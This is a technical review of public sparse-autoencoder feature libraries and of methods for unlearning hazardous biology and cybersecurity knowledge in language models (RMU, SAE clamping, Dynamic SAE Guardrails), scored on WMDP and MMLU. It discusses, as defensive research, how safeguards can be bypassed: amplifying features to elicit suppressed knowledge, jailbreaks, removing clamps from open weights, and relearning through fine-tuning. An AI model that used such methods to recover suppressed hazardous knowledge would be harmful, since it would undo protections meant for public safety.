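# Public Feature Libraries and Hazardous Knowledge in Language Models: Removal versus Elicitation

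## Public feature libraries, unlearning and elicitation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a language, a literary style or a branch of science. Since 2024, Google, Alibaba's Qwen team and others have published SAEs for models whose weights anyone can download, and the website Neuronpedia lets visitors search features by text label. A published collection of features is a feature library.

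Models also have features for biology, chemistry and computer security, and part of what a model has learned about those subjects could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. If a public index shows where a model represents a dangerous subject, a developer could use it to find the relevant features and switch them off, but someone with worse intentions could use it to turn the same features up, hoping for answers that the model does not normally give. Getting a model to show knowledge that it has but does not give by default is called elicitation. The balance between the two uses depends a good deal on who controls the computer that runs the model.

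### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers the token exists as an activation, which is simply a list of numbers. In Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries. Single entries rarely mean anything by themselves, because the model packs more concepts into the list than the list has places. An SAE tries to unpack them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write its two halves as

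$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here *x* is the activation. The encoder (upper line) computes a score for every feature in the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of those scores to zero. Some SAEs zero every score below a learned threshold, while others keep only the *k* largest. The result is *f(x)*, a long list with few non-zero entries. The decoder (lower line) multiplies each non-zero score by its feature's direction and adds the results to give *x̂*, an approximation of the original activation. The *b* terms are constant offsets. Training penalises both the approximation error and the number of features used.

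In a toy example, activations have only two numbers and the dictionary holds three features: bread, with direction (1, 0); France, with direction (0, 1); and croissants, with direction (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the threshold is 4.5. At the word "croissant" in a recipe, the activation is (3.1, 3.9). The encoder computes 3.1 for bread, 3.9 for France, and 3.1 × 0.6 + 3.9 × 0.8 = 4.98 for croissants. Only the croissant score exceeds the threshold, so one labelled number replaces the two unlabelled numbers in the activation. The decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), which misses the true activation by (0.11, −0.08).

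Every real SAE has a counterpart to the small miss. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) write the activation as the sum of the active features, an offset and an error term. Anything in the error term has no feature of its own, so nobody can look it up in a library to suppress or elicit it.

Researchers label the features afterwards. One common procedure, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), is to collect the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and have a language model summarise what they share. Another is to compare texts that have a property of interest with texts that don't, and look for the features whose average activation differs most. A label is therefore a guess from examples, and it can be too narrow. For example, the Qwen researchers looked for features behind a fault in which a model repeats itself endlessly, and found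 that the same features fired when a user had asked the model to repeat a question.

### What is public

Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models in 2024, and Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation still offers it alongside Gemma Scope 2. The newer release, from December 2025, is far larger. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it covers ten Gemma 3 models, with a base and a chat-tuned version at each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at three places, with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 262,000 features, and at four depths in each model the dictionaries go up to a million features. The weights are free to download under a permissive licence.

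*Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, adds 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, again for all layers. The largest model has 35 billion parameters. For Qwen3-8B, each dictionary has about 64,000 features, of which the SAE keeps 50 or 100 per token. Llama Scope, from 2024, is a similar suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

A downloaded SAE contains tens of thousands of unlabelled directions per layer, and Neuronpedia helps users interpret them. Its *gemma-3-27b* page has a browser for individual features and a search box for feature explanations, so users can find a feature by keyword without any training in interpretability. The site also offers steering, an API (an interface for other programs) and bulk exports. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) introduces the new suite with a guided tour of safety-relevant features in the 27-billion-parameter chat model.

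The libraries have grown, but one of their main sponsors, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has given fundamental work on SAEs a lower priority. The team mentions this in the same announcement and hopes that the tools will be useful to others. The change doesn't withdraw anything already released, but it is a reason not to assume that the known weaknesses of SAEs will soon disappear.

### Turning a feature up or down

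A feature is also a handle. The simplest way to use it is steering, which means adding a direction to the activation while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_i$$

where *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i* and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away.

Amplifying raises a feature's activation above the value it would have had. If *fᵢ* is that value and the user multiplies it by some *m* greater than 1, the activation becomes

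$$x' = x + (m-1)\,f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Unlike plain steering, this has no effect on tokens where the feature was silent.

Clamping forces the feature to a fixed value. In the version that Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used, the fixed value is a negative number −*c*, and the clamp acts only where the feature fires:

$$x' = x - (f_i(x) + c)\,d_i \quad \text{if } f_i(x) > 0$$

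In the toy case, clamping the croissant feature at −5 moves the activation from (3.1, 3.9) to about (−2.89, −4.08). Setting the feature to zero would leave only the small error term. A negative clamp therefore goes well beyond removing the concept and pushes the activation to the opposite side of the origin.

The defender and the attacker use the same arithmetic with opposite signs. The Qwen researchers tested both signs on their repetition features in Qwen3-8B. Turning the features down on text prone to looping reduced the looping, and turning them up on normal text caused it.

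The results are less symmetrical than the formula. The same team had first tried steering to produce better answers for training, but dropped the idea because steering alone could not yield correct responses on tasks that need precise multi-step reasoning, and it could make the text less fluent. They turned to producing bad examples instead, reasoning that undesirable behaviour is easier to induce than correct behaviour. This work did not involve hazardous knowledge, but it suggests that using a feature to spoil an answer is easier than using one to supply an answer, which would favour the defender.

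### Refusing, suppressing and lacking

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a croissant recipe and does not get one. Its developers may have trained it to refuse such requests, which leaves the recipe intact in the model. Refusal training is the usual safeguard for hazardous subjects, and people get around it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make the model answer anyway.

The recipe may also be suppressed, meaning that it is still in the model but something, such as a clamp on the croissant feature, stops it from reaching the output. The model may then produce a wrong recipe or incoherent text, with no sign that it still contains the right one. Farrell and colleagues state that their own method suppresses knowledge, since it changes activations and leaves the original knowledge in the weights.

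Or the model may lack the recipe, either because it never learned it or because someone deleted it. Deletion here means that nobody can recover the knowledge from the weights or activations.

Unlearning means changing a trained model, or the way it runs, so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. In the standard ideal, as Muhamed and colleagues describe it, the training data is divided into a forget set, which stands for the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which stands for the rest. A perfectly unlearned model would be indistinguishable from one trained only on the retain set. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much, so researchers look for approximations, which can either suppress the knowledge or delete it.

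A user who only asks for the recipe will find it hard to tell whether it has been suppressed or deleted, or whether the model is just refusing to give it. Researchers use elicitation to distinguish suppression from deletion. If a technique recovers the recipe without supplying it, the model still had it. If every technique fails, the case for deletion is stronger, but how much stronger depends on how thorough the attempts were, because a better technique might still recover the recipe.

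### WMDP and MMLU

Most of the experiments on hazardous knowledge score models with a single test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Because a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would itself be a hazard, its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. The test has 3,668 four-choice questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Specialists removed anything they considered sensitive, and outside lawyers helped check the remainder against American export controls.

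The biology part has 1,273 questions, the cybersecurity part 1,987 and the chemistry part 408. Broadly, the biology questions cover the history of biological weapons and laboratory methods with both peaceful and harmful uses. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack, and the chemistry questions range from obtaining materials to using a finished product.

WMDP is a proxy in both subject matter and format. It covers near-dangerous rather than dangerous knowledge, and picking the right answer out of four is very different from carrying out a project. Li and colleagues accept that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a workable sequence of steps. To check the gap between near-dangerous and dangerous knowledge, they used 122 biology questions that their experts had removed from the test as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open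 model, scored about the same on these private questions as on the public biology questions before unlearning, and both scores fell to about the same level afterward. This is decent but narrow support for the proxy, because it comes from one model with seven billion parameters, one subject, and the same multiple-choice format in both sets.

Li and colleagues also infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. This inference is sensible for a model nobody has tampered with, but much weaker for one altered to lower its score, since suppressing knowledge without removing it also lowers the score.

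An unlearning method that ruined a model would look successful on WMDP. Researchers therefore also use MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with subjects from history to computer science, and look for a method that lowers WMDP accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing while leaving MMLU accuracy unchanged. The choice of MMLU subjects matters, because geography scores are a poor measure of collateral damage from removing virology knowledge.

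### RMU, the usual baseline

The same paper introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method against which later work usually compares itself. RMU fine-tunes the model's weights with a two-part objective, which in simplified notation is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{forget}\,\lVert x_{new} - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{retain}\,\lVert x_{new} - x_{old} \rVert^2$$

On the forget set, the left-hand term pulls the activations of the model being trained, *x_new*, towards *c u*, where *u* is a fixed random direction and the constant *c* scales it to an unusually large magnitude. Later layers can extract little useful information from such an activation. On the retain set, the right-hand term keeps activations close to the original model's, *x_old*, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The team computed the loss at one layer and updated the weights of only three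 layers. They used biology papers and material from GitHub as forget sets, and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They did not apply the method to chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

Li and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, before and after RMU:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
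| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The three older methods that the team tried on Zephyr-7B did worse on both counts. SCRUB lowered the biology score the most of the three, but only to 43.8, and it cut the model's score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43.

Some damage to subjects close to the hazardous knowledge targeted for removal does not show up in the steady MMLU averages. RMU left accuracy on college biology and college computer science largely intact, but accuracy fell steeply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which are introductory and mostly harmless.

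Li and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that RMU deletes knowledge. First, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's activations, and the probes did barely better than chance at every layer. Second, they ran an automated attack that jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, although this trial used just two prompts. They acknowledged that a method that modifies three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

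Later work supports this caution. Farrell and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered a significant fraction of the original knowledge from an RMU model by intervening on its activations, without further training. Much of RMU's effect is therefore suppression, even though it edits the weights. Farrell and colleagues also found that their own RMU version of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, chose option A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% for the original. A score near chance can come from a bias toward one answer letter.

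### Who runs the model

Companies offer many models only as a service, so users send and receive text, perhaps with some probabilities, but cannot access the activations. Suppression can be enough in this case. A clamp runs on the provider's machines and users cannot remove it, so Farrell and colleagues think their method may still be useful there even though the knowledge stays in the weights. If the provider also sells fine-tuning, it can apply unlearning again after a customer's training and before anyone uses the model. Li and colleagues would combine this with structured access, which gives ordinary users the unlearned model and verified researchers the full one. Clamping suits that arrangement well because the provider can keep one set of weights and leave the clamp off for approved users.

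A user who holds the weights can leave out a clamp, which is only a few lines of code. Unlearning that edits the weights stays in the file, but the user can still inspect and alter every activation, and can also train the model further, which often brings unlearned knowledge back (relearning). Li and colleagues do not intend RMU to withstand relearning in open models.

A feature library works only for someone who can read and change activations, so the public libraries are of little direct use against a model that sits behind a provider's service. If the provider is serving an open model with a clamp on top, an attacker can simply download the original, which has no clamp. A library is more relevant when the attacker has the weights of a model that still contains the knowledge but refuses to give it or has had it suppressed by an edit to the weights. Even then, the attacker could use clever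 prompting or further training, neither of which needs a library. The library may also no longer fit an edited model, because it was trained on the original model's activations and RMU is designed to shift the activations on hazardous text.

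## The first test on biology questions in 2024

The negative clamp comes from an experiment that Farrell and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop on safe generative AI in 2024. Using the chat versions of Gemma 2B and its successor, Gemma 2 2B, they tested whether SAE features could be used to stop a model from answering WMDP's biology questions without affecting its other abilities.

For the older model, the team trained its own SAE on 120 million tokens of web text. It has about 16,000 features, of which roughly 20 fire on any one token. It reads the activations at layer 9, which the team picked after checking which layers affected the answers to a sample of the questions. For the newer model, they used Gemma Scope. Google had trained those SAEs on the base model, but the team wanted to use the chat version, which answers the questions better. To see whether the SAEs would carry over,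 they replaced each activation with the SAE's approximation. The loss, or the model's average error in predicting the next token, rose by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, so the SAE fitted both about equally well. A defender or an attacker can therefore use a library made for one version of a model on a close relative. Clamping avoids this extra loss because it changes only what the chosen features contribute and leaves the rest of the activation, including the error term, unchanged.

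### Choosing the features

The main selection method compares how often each feature fires on two bodies of text. If *pᵢ* is the share of a text on which feature *i* is active, the chosen set is

$$S = \operatorname{top}_n\,\{\,p_i^{forget} \;:\; p_i^{retain} < \tau\,\}$$

The method discards every feature that fires on more than a small share τ of the retain set, then keeps the *n* remaining features that fire most often on the forget set. If the aim were to remove knowledge of baking, the method would discard a feature for commas, which fires constantly on recipes but also on everything else, and keep a feature for oven temperatures, which is common in recipes and rare elsewhere. One selection for the newer model, at layer 3, used a threshold of 1% and kept 20 features.

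This procedure needs an SAE and two collections of text. It does not use labels, the searchable descriptions that make a feature library convenient.

The comparison cannot separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology, since both are common in biology papers and rare in general text. The team checked for side effects in subjects other than biology, so their figures don't show how much harmless biology the model lost. RMU's steep losses on introductory virology suggest this could be a real problem.

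Farrell and colleagues also tried choosing features from the test questions. For each question, they estimated how much every feature raised the score of the right answer above the wrong ones, then checked whether clamping each of the 20 strongest changed the answer. They dropped any feature that caused more than a few errors on 300 unrelated MMLU questions, partly to remove features that respond to the multiple-choice format rather than to biology. They also found it useful to remove another 3 to 5% of the features, which added a lot of loss for hardly any extra unlearning. The team did not settle on a best method. On the older model, this one caused slightly fewer side effects than comparing frequencies, but it carries a greater risk of finding features that happen to disrupt answers to these particular questions, so they also ran a version that chose features on one part of the questions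 and tested them on another.

### Why only 172 questions counted

A small model often gets a multiple-choice question right by luck, or because it favours one letter. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and a model that always chooses A will be right in six of them. Farrell and colleagues therefore asked every question in all 24 orders and kept only those the model answered correctly each time. The older model answered 172 of the 1,273 biology questions, or about 14%, correctly in every order.

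The rule makes a lost answer more informative. If a model answers a question correctly 24 times out of 24 and then gets it wrong with a clamp in place, the clamp is almost certainly responsible. But the rule also leaves a small and unrepresentative sample. It contains the questions that a model with two billion parameters answers most reliably, which probably cover more widely taught material, so the results may not carry over to obscure knowledge in a larger model.

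Shuffling the options removes the advantage of favouring one letter but leaves clues in their wording. The longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions, compared with the 25% expected if length carried no information. Answers such as "All of the above" are also usually correct, and the older model tends to choose them wherever they appear, even when they are listed first, where the phrase makes no sense.

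To find out how much this mattered, the team removed the question and showed the model only the four options. It still picked the right one in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172 questions, and in at least 20 orders for 72 of them. The model may therefore be recognising the look of a correct answer for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the sample. An intervention that stopped it from doing so would lower the WMDP score without removing any knowledge of biology. The same weakness affects every other experiment that relies on these questions, including those that use them to show that knowledge has come back.

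### A feature for natural selection

The paper's clearest result involves one feature, which responds to text about natural selection, and one question, which the older model answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. The team set the feature's activation to a range of values and measured the probabilities of the four answers. Setting it to zero did not change the model's answer, but at about −20 the model switched to a wrong one.

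Clamping a feature at −20 changes the activation much more than zeroing it does. For example, if a feature is firing at 5, zeroing it moves the activation by 5 units along the feature's direction, while the clamp moves it by 25, to a region the model may seldom or never reach on ordinary text.

Zeroing the natural selection feature should have removed the knowledge if the feature held it, but it did not. The model may also represent natural selection in other features and in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture, which later layers can still use. In *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that steering a few important features can change a model's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many, whereas zeroing removes the concept's influence only if one has found all the features that represent it. They treat zeroing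 as the stricter test of whether features isolate a concept.

Another explanation is that the feature mainly marks the topic. On this view, the fact is stored in the weights of later layers, which retrieve it when the activation indicates a question about evolution. Setting the feature to a strong negative value disrupts the retrieval but leaves the stored fact unchanged. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

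A harmless case from another model fits the idea that a model can retain knowledge that no longer appears in its output. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French, but the model could still understand it and its MMLU performance held up. Suppression worked better here than zeroing did in the biology case, since one feature was enough to change the output.

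The failure of zeroing also suggests a limit on elicitation. If a feature marks a topic but does not contain the facts, an attacker who turns it up may get a model that talks more about evolution, but could at most bring out knowledge already in the weights. This is an inference from the results of Farrell and colleagues, who studied suppression and did not test this.

### Many features against RMU

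One feature affects only a few questions, so the team clamped several at once, which let them suppress several biology topics. They compared the results with those of RMU and measured the damage as lost accuracy on MMLU questions unrelated to biology and added loss on OpenWebText, a large collection of ordinary web pages.

At similar levels of unlearning, clamping hurt performance on the unrelated questions more than RMU did, but it increased loss on the web pages less. The smaller increase in loss is expected because most web pages have little to do with biology and don't activate the clamp, whereas RMU's changes to the weights affect every token.

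The damage to unrelated questions is harder to explain. Some of the chosen features may respond partly to the exam format, although the team's filtering step was meant to catch them, and clamping those features would disrupt a geography question as readily as a biology one. Average loss can also hide the damage, because a clamp that ruins the prediction on one token in a thousand barely changes the average, even if that token decides an answer. For someone who wants a model to answer questions, the MMLU result is more relevant than average loss, and RMU did better on MMLU. Later SAE methods, including the one from Muhamed and colleagues, outperformed RMU.

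Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before this kind of unlearning could match methods based on fine-tuning. In the workshop abstract, they wrote that individual features can be used to unlearn "biology-related knowledge" with minimal side effects. In the revised paper, they narrowed this claim to "a subset of WMDP-Bio questions", which is what the evidence supports.

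### Swapping in random directions

A clamp uses an SAE's encoder to determine when to intervene and its decoder to set the direction of the push. To test whether the direction mattered, the team kept the timing and replaced each feature's direction with a random one. They compared real and random directions at various clamp strengths, plotting biology accuracy against the loss added on web text.

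If the features' directions represent the relevant concepts, pushing against them should remove more biology knowledge than pushing in random directions, for the same amount of damage. If random directions do just as well, the unlearning comes from disruption, and almost any sufficiently hard push on biology tokens would work.

The real directions had the advantage over random ones in one model but not in the other. The experiments differed in the model, the SAE and the SAE's training data, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference in results. Two models are also too few to show which result is typical.

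Where random directions work well enough, the SAE is detecting biology text and the intervention is crudely disrupting the model's response to it. RMU is similar, since it also pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. If a random direction works, there is no reason to think that the feature's own direction contains the knowledge, which weakens the case that it would help an attacker extract that knowledge. Even in the model where the real directions did better, the knowledge stayed in the weights, as the paper acknowledges.

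### From an experiment to a standard test

The three researchers who wrote the 2024 paper then helped build SAEBench, which scores SAEs on eight measures. One of these is unlearning, and its test closely follows the 2024 paper's procedure. Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to evaluate more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, along with part of the Gemma Scope library.

The forget set is 1,024 passages of biology text from the WMDP project, and the retain set is 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. SAEBench chooses features by comparing their frequencies in the two sets, as above, and clamps them. It tests each SAE with two thresholds, two numbers of features (10 and 20) and four clamp strengths, for a total of 16 combinations. For each combination, it measures accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and on four MMLU subjects far from biology: American history, geography, computer science and human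 aging. It uses only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in every ordering of the answer choices, so accuracy starts at 1.

The scoring rule discards any combination that lowers MMLU accuracy to 0.99 or below, then takes the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. Suppose the strongest clamp lowers biology accuracy to 0.60 and MMLU accuracy to 0.97, while a gentler one lowers them to 0.85 and 0.995. Only the gentler clamp qualifies, so the result is 0.85. Higher published scores mean better unlearning, so the score is probably one minus the remaining accuracy, or 0.15 in this hypothetical case.

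The scores depend heavily on the layer. Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. At the deepest layer tested in each model, the scores were close to zero regardless of dictionary size. Earlier layers did best, as Farrell and colleagues had also found.

A likely reason is that the model moves information to later tokens as it passes through the layers. SAEBench reports that, in its separate spelling test, removing a feature at the original word has no effect in late layers, because the model has already copied what it needs to the final token. Clamping a feature at the biology words of a question in late layers would be too late for the same reason. A well-labelled feature from a late layer of a public library may therefore detect the subject reliably without influencing the answer.

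Even a middle layer can give a weak result. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists the scores for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features at layer 12. Its unlearning score is 0.08, which would mean that the best permitted clamp made the model get wrong about 8% of the biology questions it had reliably answered. Yet replacing the activations with the SAE's approximations preserves almost all of the model's predictive performance (a score of 0.99). The SAE also scores 0.83 on automated interpretability, which measures how well a language model can predict from a feature's description where the feature will fire. A feature library can therefore be accurate and easy to read but give little control over what the model knows.

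Better SAE designs did not clearly improve unlearning. An older design, the ReLU SAE, did worse than its successors on five of the eight measures but about as well on unlearning. The Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, led on most of the measures but had no comparable lead on unlearning. The qualities that newer designs improve may matter little for suppression, or the test may be too coarse to detect them.

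There are reasons to doubt the test. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough to give meaningful results on only one of the existing unlearning test sets, so the whole score depends on the WMDP biology questions that the model firmly knows, with the wording clues described earlier. SAEBench also picks the best of 16 combinations on the same questions it uses for scoring, which would tend to raise every SAE's score a little. On the other hand, requiring MMLU accuracy above 0.99 is strict, and a low score may mean only that the clamp caused more side effects than the rule allows.

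The main audit of the benchmark, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), does not settle the matter either. It omits the unlearning score because that score needs chat models and the other tests use base models. Chanin calls SAEBench the de facto standard and checks six of its measures. He scored SAEs repeatedly as he trained them, reasoning that a sound measure should not get worse as an SAE improves. Two measures of how cleanly features separate concepts, SCR and TPP, did get worse at some settings, and he advises against using them.

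Meanwhile, researchers have been using these scores to judge new work. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), for example, reported that a short extra round of training raised the SCR and TPP scores for one family of SAEs but lowered the unlearning score. After Chanin's audit, the two gains are doubtful, and it is unclear whether the drop in the unlearning score is real.

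## Suppressing features only when a question is on the topic

A fixed clamp acts on each token separately, so if a chosen biology feature fires on one word of a geography question, the clamp changes the activation at that word. Muhamed and colleagues designed Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG) to avoid this. DSG measures how much of a text activates the chosen features and clamps them only if that share is unusually large.

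### From feature scores to a gate

DSG scores each feature by its average squared activation on the forget set and on the retain set, then divides one by the other:

$$r_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{forget}[f_j^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{retain}[f_j^2]}$$

Farrell and colleagues had counted only how often a feature fires. Squaring the activation also accounts for how strongly it fires. DSG selects the features with the highest ratios, then keeps a small number of these with the highest scores on the forget set. This second step removes features that are distinctive but almost never active.

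The team justifies the squares with a simplified model of the network, in which the output shifts in proportion to the change in a feature, with the same sensitivity in every context. The effect of zeroing a feature then grows with the square of its activation, multiplied by a sensitivity that differs between features. Division cancels the sensitivity, so the ratio measures how much more the feature matters on the forget set. But this derivation assumes that features are zeroed, whereas DSG clamps them to a strongly negative value. When that value is much larger in magnitude than a feature's usual activation, the size of the change hardly depends on the activation, so the score is a weaker guide to the clamp's effect.

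With the features chosen, DSG computes for any text *x* the share of tokens on which at least one of them fires:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens with at least one chosen feature active}}{\text{all tokens in } x}$$

It does this for every passage in the retain set and sets a threshold τ that only a small percentage of those passages exceed. When a user sends a question, DSG compares the question's share with τ. At or below the threshold, the model runs unchanged. Above it, DSG forces every chosen feature to −*c* on every token, including tokens where the feature was silent:

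$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} (f_i(x) + c)\,d_i \quad \text{if } \rho > \tau$$

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop answering questions about baking. All the numbers in this example are invented. The forget set is a pile of recipes, the retain set is general web text, and four features have these average squared activations:

| Feature | Recipes | Web text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dough | 4.0 | 0.02 | 200 |
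| Ovens | 3.0 | 0.03 | 100 |
| Saffron | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Commas | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |

DSG drops the comma feature because its ratio is too low, and the saffron feature because it rarely fires, despite its high ratio. That leaves the features for dough and ovens. On 95% of the web passages, these two features fire on no more than 12% of tokens, so DSG sets the threshold at 12%.

A user asks how long croissant dough should rest before it goes in the oven. At least one of the two features fires on 6 of the question's 15 tokens, or 40%, so the gate opens and the clamp spoils the answer. Another user asks why layers of rock fold like dough under pressure. The dough feature fires on one of 12 tokens, or about 8%, so the gate stays closed and the model answers normally. A fixed clamp would have altered the activation at "dough" in both questions.

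In a short text, one extra token can change the share a lot. If a second token of the rock question had activated a feature, the share would have been 17% and the gate would have opened. In a long text, the share can be too low. A few lines about croissants in a long letter about train travel might not reach 12%. Muhamed and colleagues prove that, with the same features, a gate reduces interventions on the retain set without missing any of the forget set, but only if every forget text that activates the features has a share above the threshold. Where the shares of the two sets overlap, a gate that protects ordinary text also leaves some forget text unsuppressed.

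Using a share instead of a count matters because the developer sets the threshold on Wikipedia passages and then applies it to exam questions, which are much shorter. The team compared the distributions with a distance that is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With shares, the distance from Wikipedia was 0.38 for MMLU and 0.90 for the WMDP biology questions. With counts, it was 0.88 for MMLU and 0.41 for the WMDP biology questions, so ordinary exam questions looked less like Wikipedia than the hazardous ones did. A distance of 0.38 is still large enough that the false-alarm rate on exam questions could be well above the rate the developer chose.

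### Results on biology and cybersecurity

Muhamed and colleagues tested DSG on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with a Gemma Scope SAE from an early layer. As in SAEBench, they used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, which left 522 biology and 275 cybersecurity questions. For each method, they report the setting with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that kept at least 99% of the original MMLU accuracy. All figures are percentages:

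| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed clamping | 59.22 | 99.03 | 52.73 | 99.19 |
| RMU | 50.00 | 99.47 | 88.00 | 99.19 |
| DSG | 29.64 | 99.34 | 26.74 | 99.73 |

DSG brought accuracy on both subjects close to chance. Four other methods, which edit the weights, left accuracy at about 95% or higher under the same rule.

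Choosing the best setting on the questions used for scoring inflates every method's results, but DSG had fewer chances to benefit than its two closest competitors. The listed options allow 48 combinations for DSG, 150 for fixed clamping and 280 for RMU. The cybersecurity comparison is less reliable because RMU did unusually badly there, although it had brought Zephyr-7B close to chance on that subject in the original WMDP paper. Muhamed and colleagues think the small cybersecurity forget set probably caused the poor result.

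The MMLU columns cover a few distant subjects. For the cybersecurity test, the team replaced computer science with biology, so the 99.73% does not show whether the model could still answer harmless questions about computers. They did test closely related material in another experiment. They trained a model on the Harry Potter books, then tried to make it forget them while keeping what it knew from a fan encyclopaedia. DSG cut the score for knowledge of the books from 33.90 to 1.79, while the encyclopaedia score rose slightly, from 35.28 to 37.10. RMU lowered the book score only to 32.59. This is good evidence that the gate can separate closely related texts, but the model had only just learned the material, which may make it easier to isolate than biology learned over a whole training run.

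On MT-Bench, which rates general conversation, the original model scored 7.36 and the version with the biology guardrail scored 7.78, with a standard deviation of 0.16 over five runs. A gate that stays shut in ordinary conversation should not change the score, and there is no obvious reason why suppressing biology features would improve it.

### What the gate contributes

DSG differs from the 2024 method in having a gate and in how it chooses features, so the team tested the two changes separately on the biology questions. With a fixed clamp in both cases, choosing features by squared activation lowered WMDP accuracy by 8% more on average than choosing them by frequency, and MMLU accuracy was similar.

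They then compared a fixed clamp with a gated one, using the new features for both. A strong fixed clamp suppressed the biology answers but also reduced MMLU accuracy. The gated clamp suppressed them at least as well in most cases and kept MMLU accuracy above 99%. The gate therefore helps mainly by allowing a strong clamp with little loss of general accuracy, because ordinary questions rarely trigger it. Part of the gain on the biology questions may instead come from the gated clamp acting on every token of a flagged text, while the fixed one acts only where a feature fires.

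Raising the threshold protected MMLU accuracy but let more hazardous questions through, and lowering it did the opposite. Results changed little over a wide range of clamp strengths. With only a fifth of the forget and retain sets, DSG still kept biology accuracy below 40%.

### Further training behind a provider's interface

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether DSG withstands relearning. They assumed that the provider controls the model and that a customer can send questions and pay for fine-tuning but cannot touch the weights, the activations or the guardrail.

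Fine-tuning on the WMDP biology questions quickly restored the RMU model's accuracy, which ended up higher than the original model's after the same training. Adding DSG to the RMU model when it answered questions kept accuracy near chance throughout training. DSG protected the original model less well, and that model's accuracy rose gradually as training went on.

The provider can also keep the guardrail active during the customer's training. A clamped feature has a constant value, so training cannot use it to reconnect a question to its answer. Accuracy then stayed at chance for more than half of the training run before recovering. The guardrail also lowered MMLU accuracy somewhat in the later stages.

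DSG probably withstands fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes activations much less than one might expect. The team compared activations before and after training and found that their directions and sizes had barely changed, so the SAE still detected the topic. The experiment is a better test of blocking than of recovery, because a model that had never known any biology could also learn the answers from the test questions. A rising score therefore does not prove that old knowledge came back. Muhamed and colleagues also warn that DSG does not guarantee complete removal.

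### Changing the detector and the disruption

DSG has two separable parts, a detector that checks whether a text is on the topic and a disruption that spoils the answer. Other teams have kept this arrangement and changed one or both parts.

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) clamped one feature in the base version of Gemma 2 2B whenever any of a chosen set of other features, all related to biology, fired above a small threshold. The clamp set the feature, which Neuronpedia labels as related to refusal, to a large negative value. Accuracy on all 1,273 biology questions fell from 58.6% to 27.2%.

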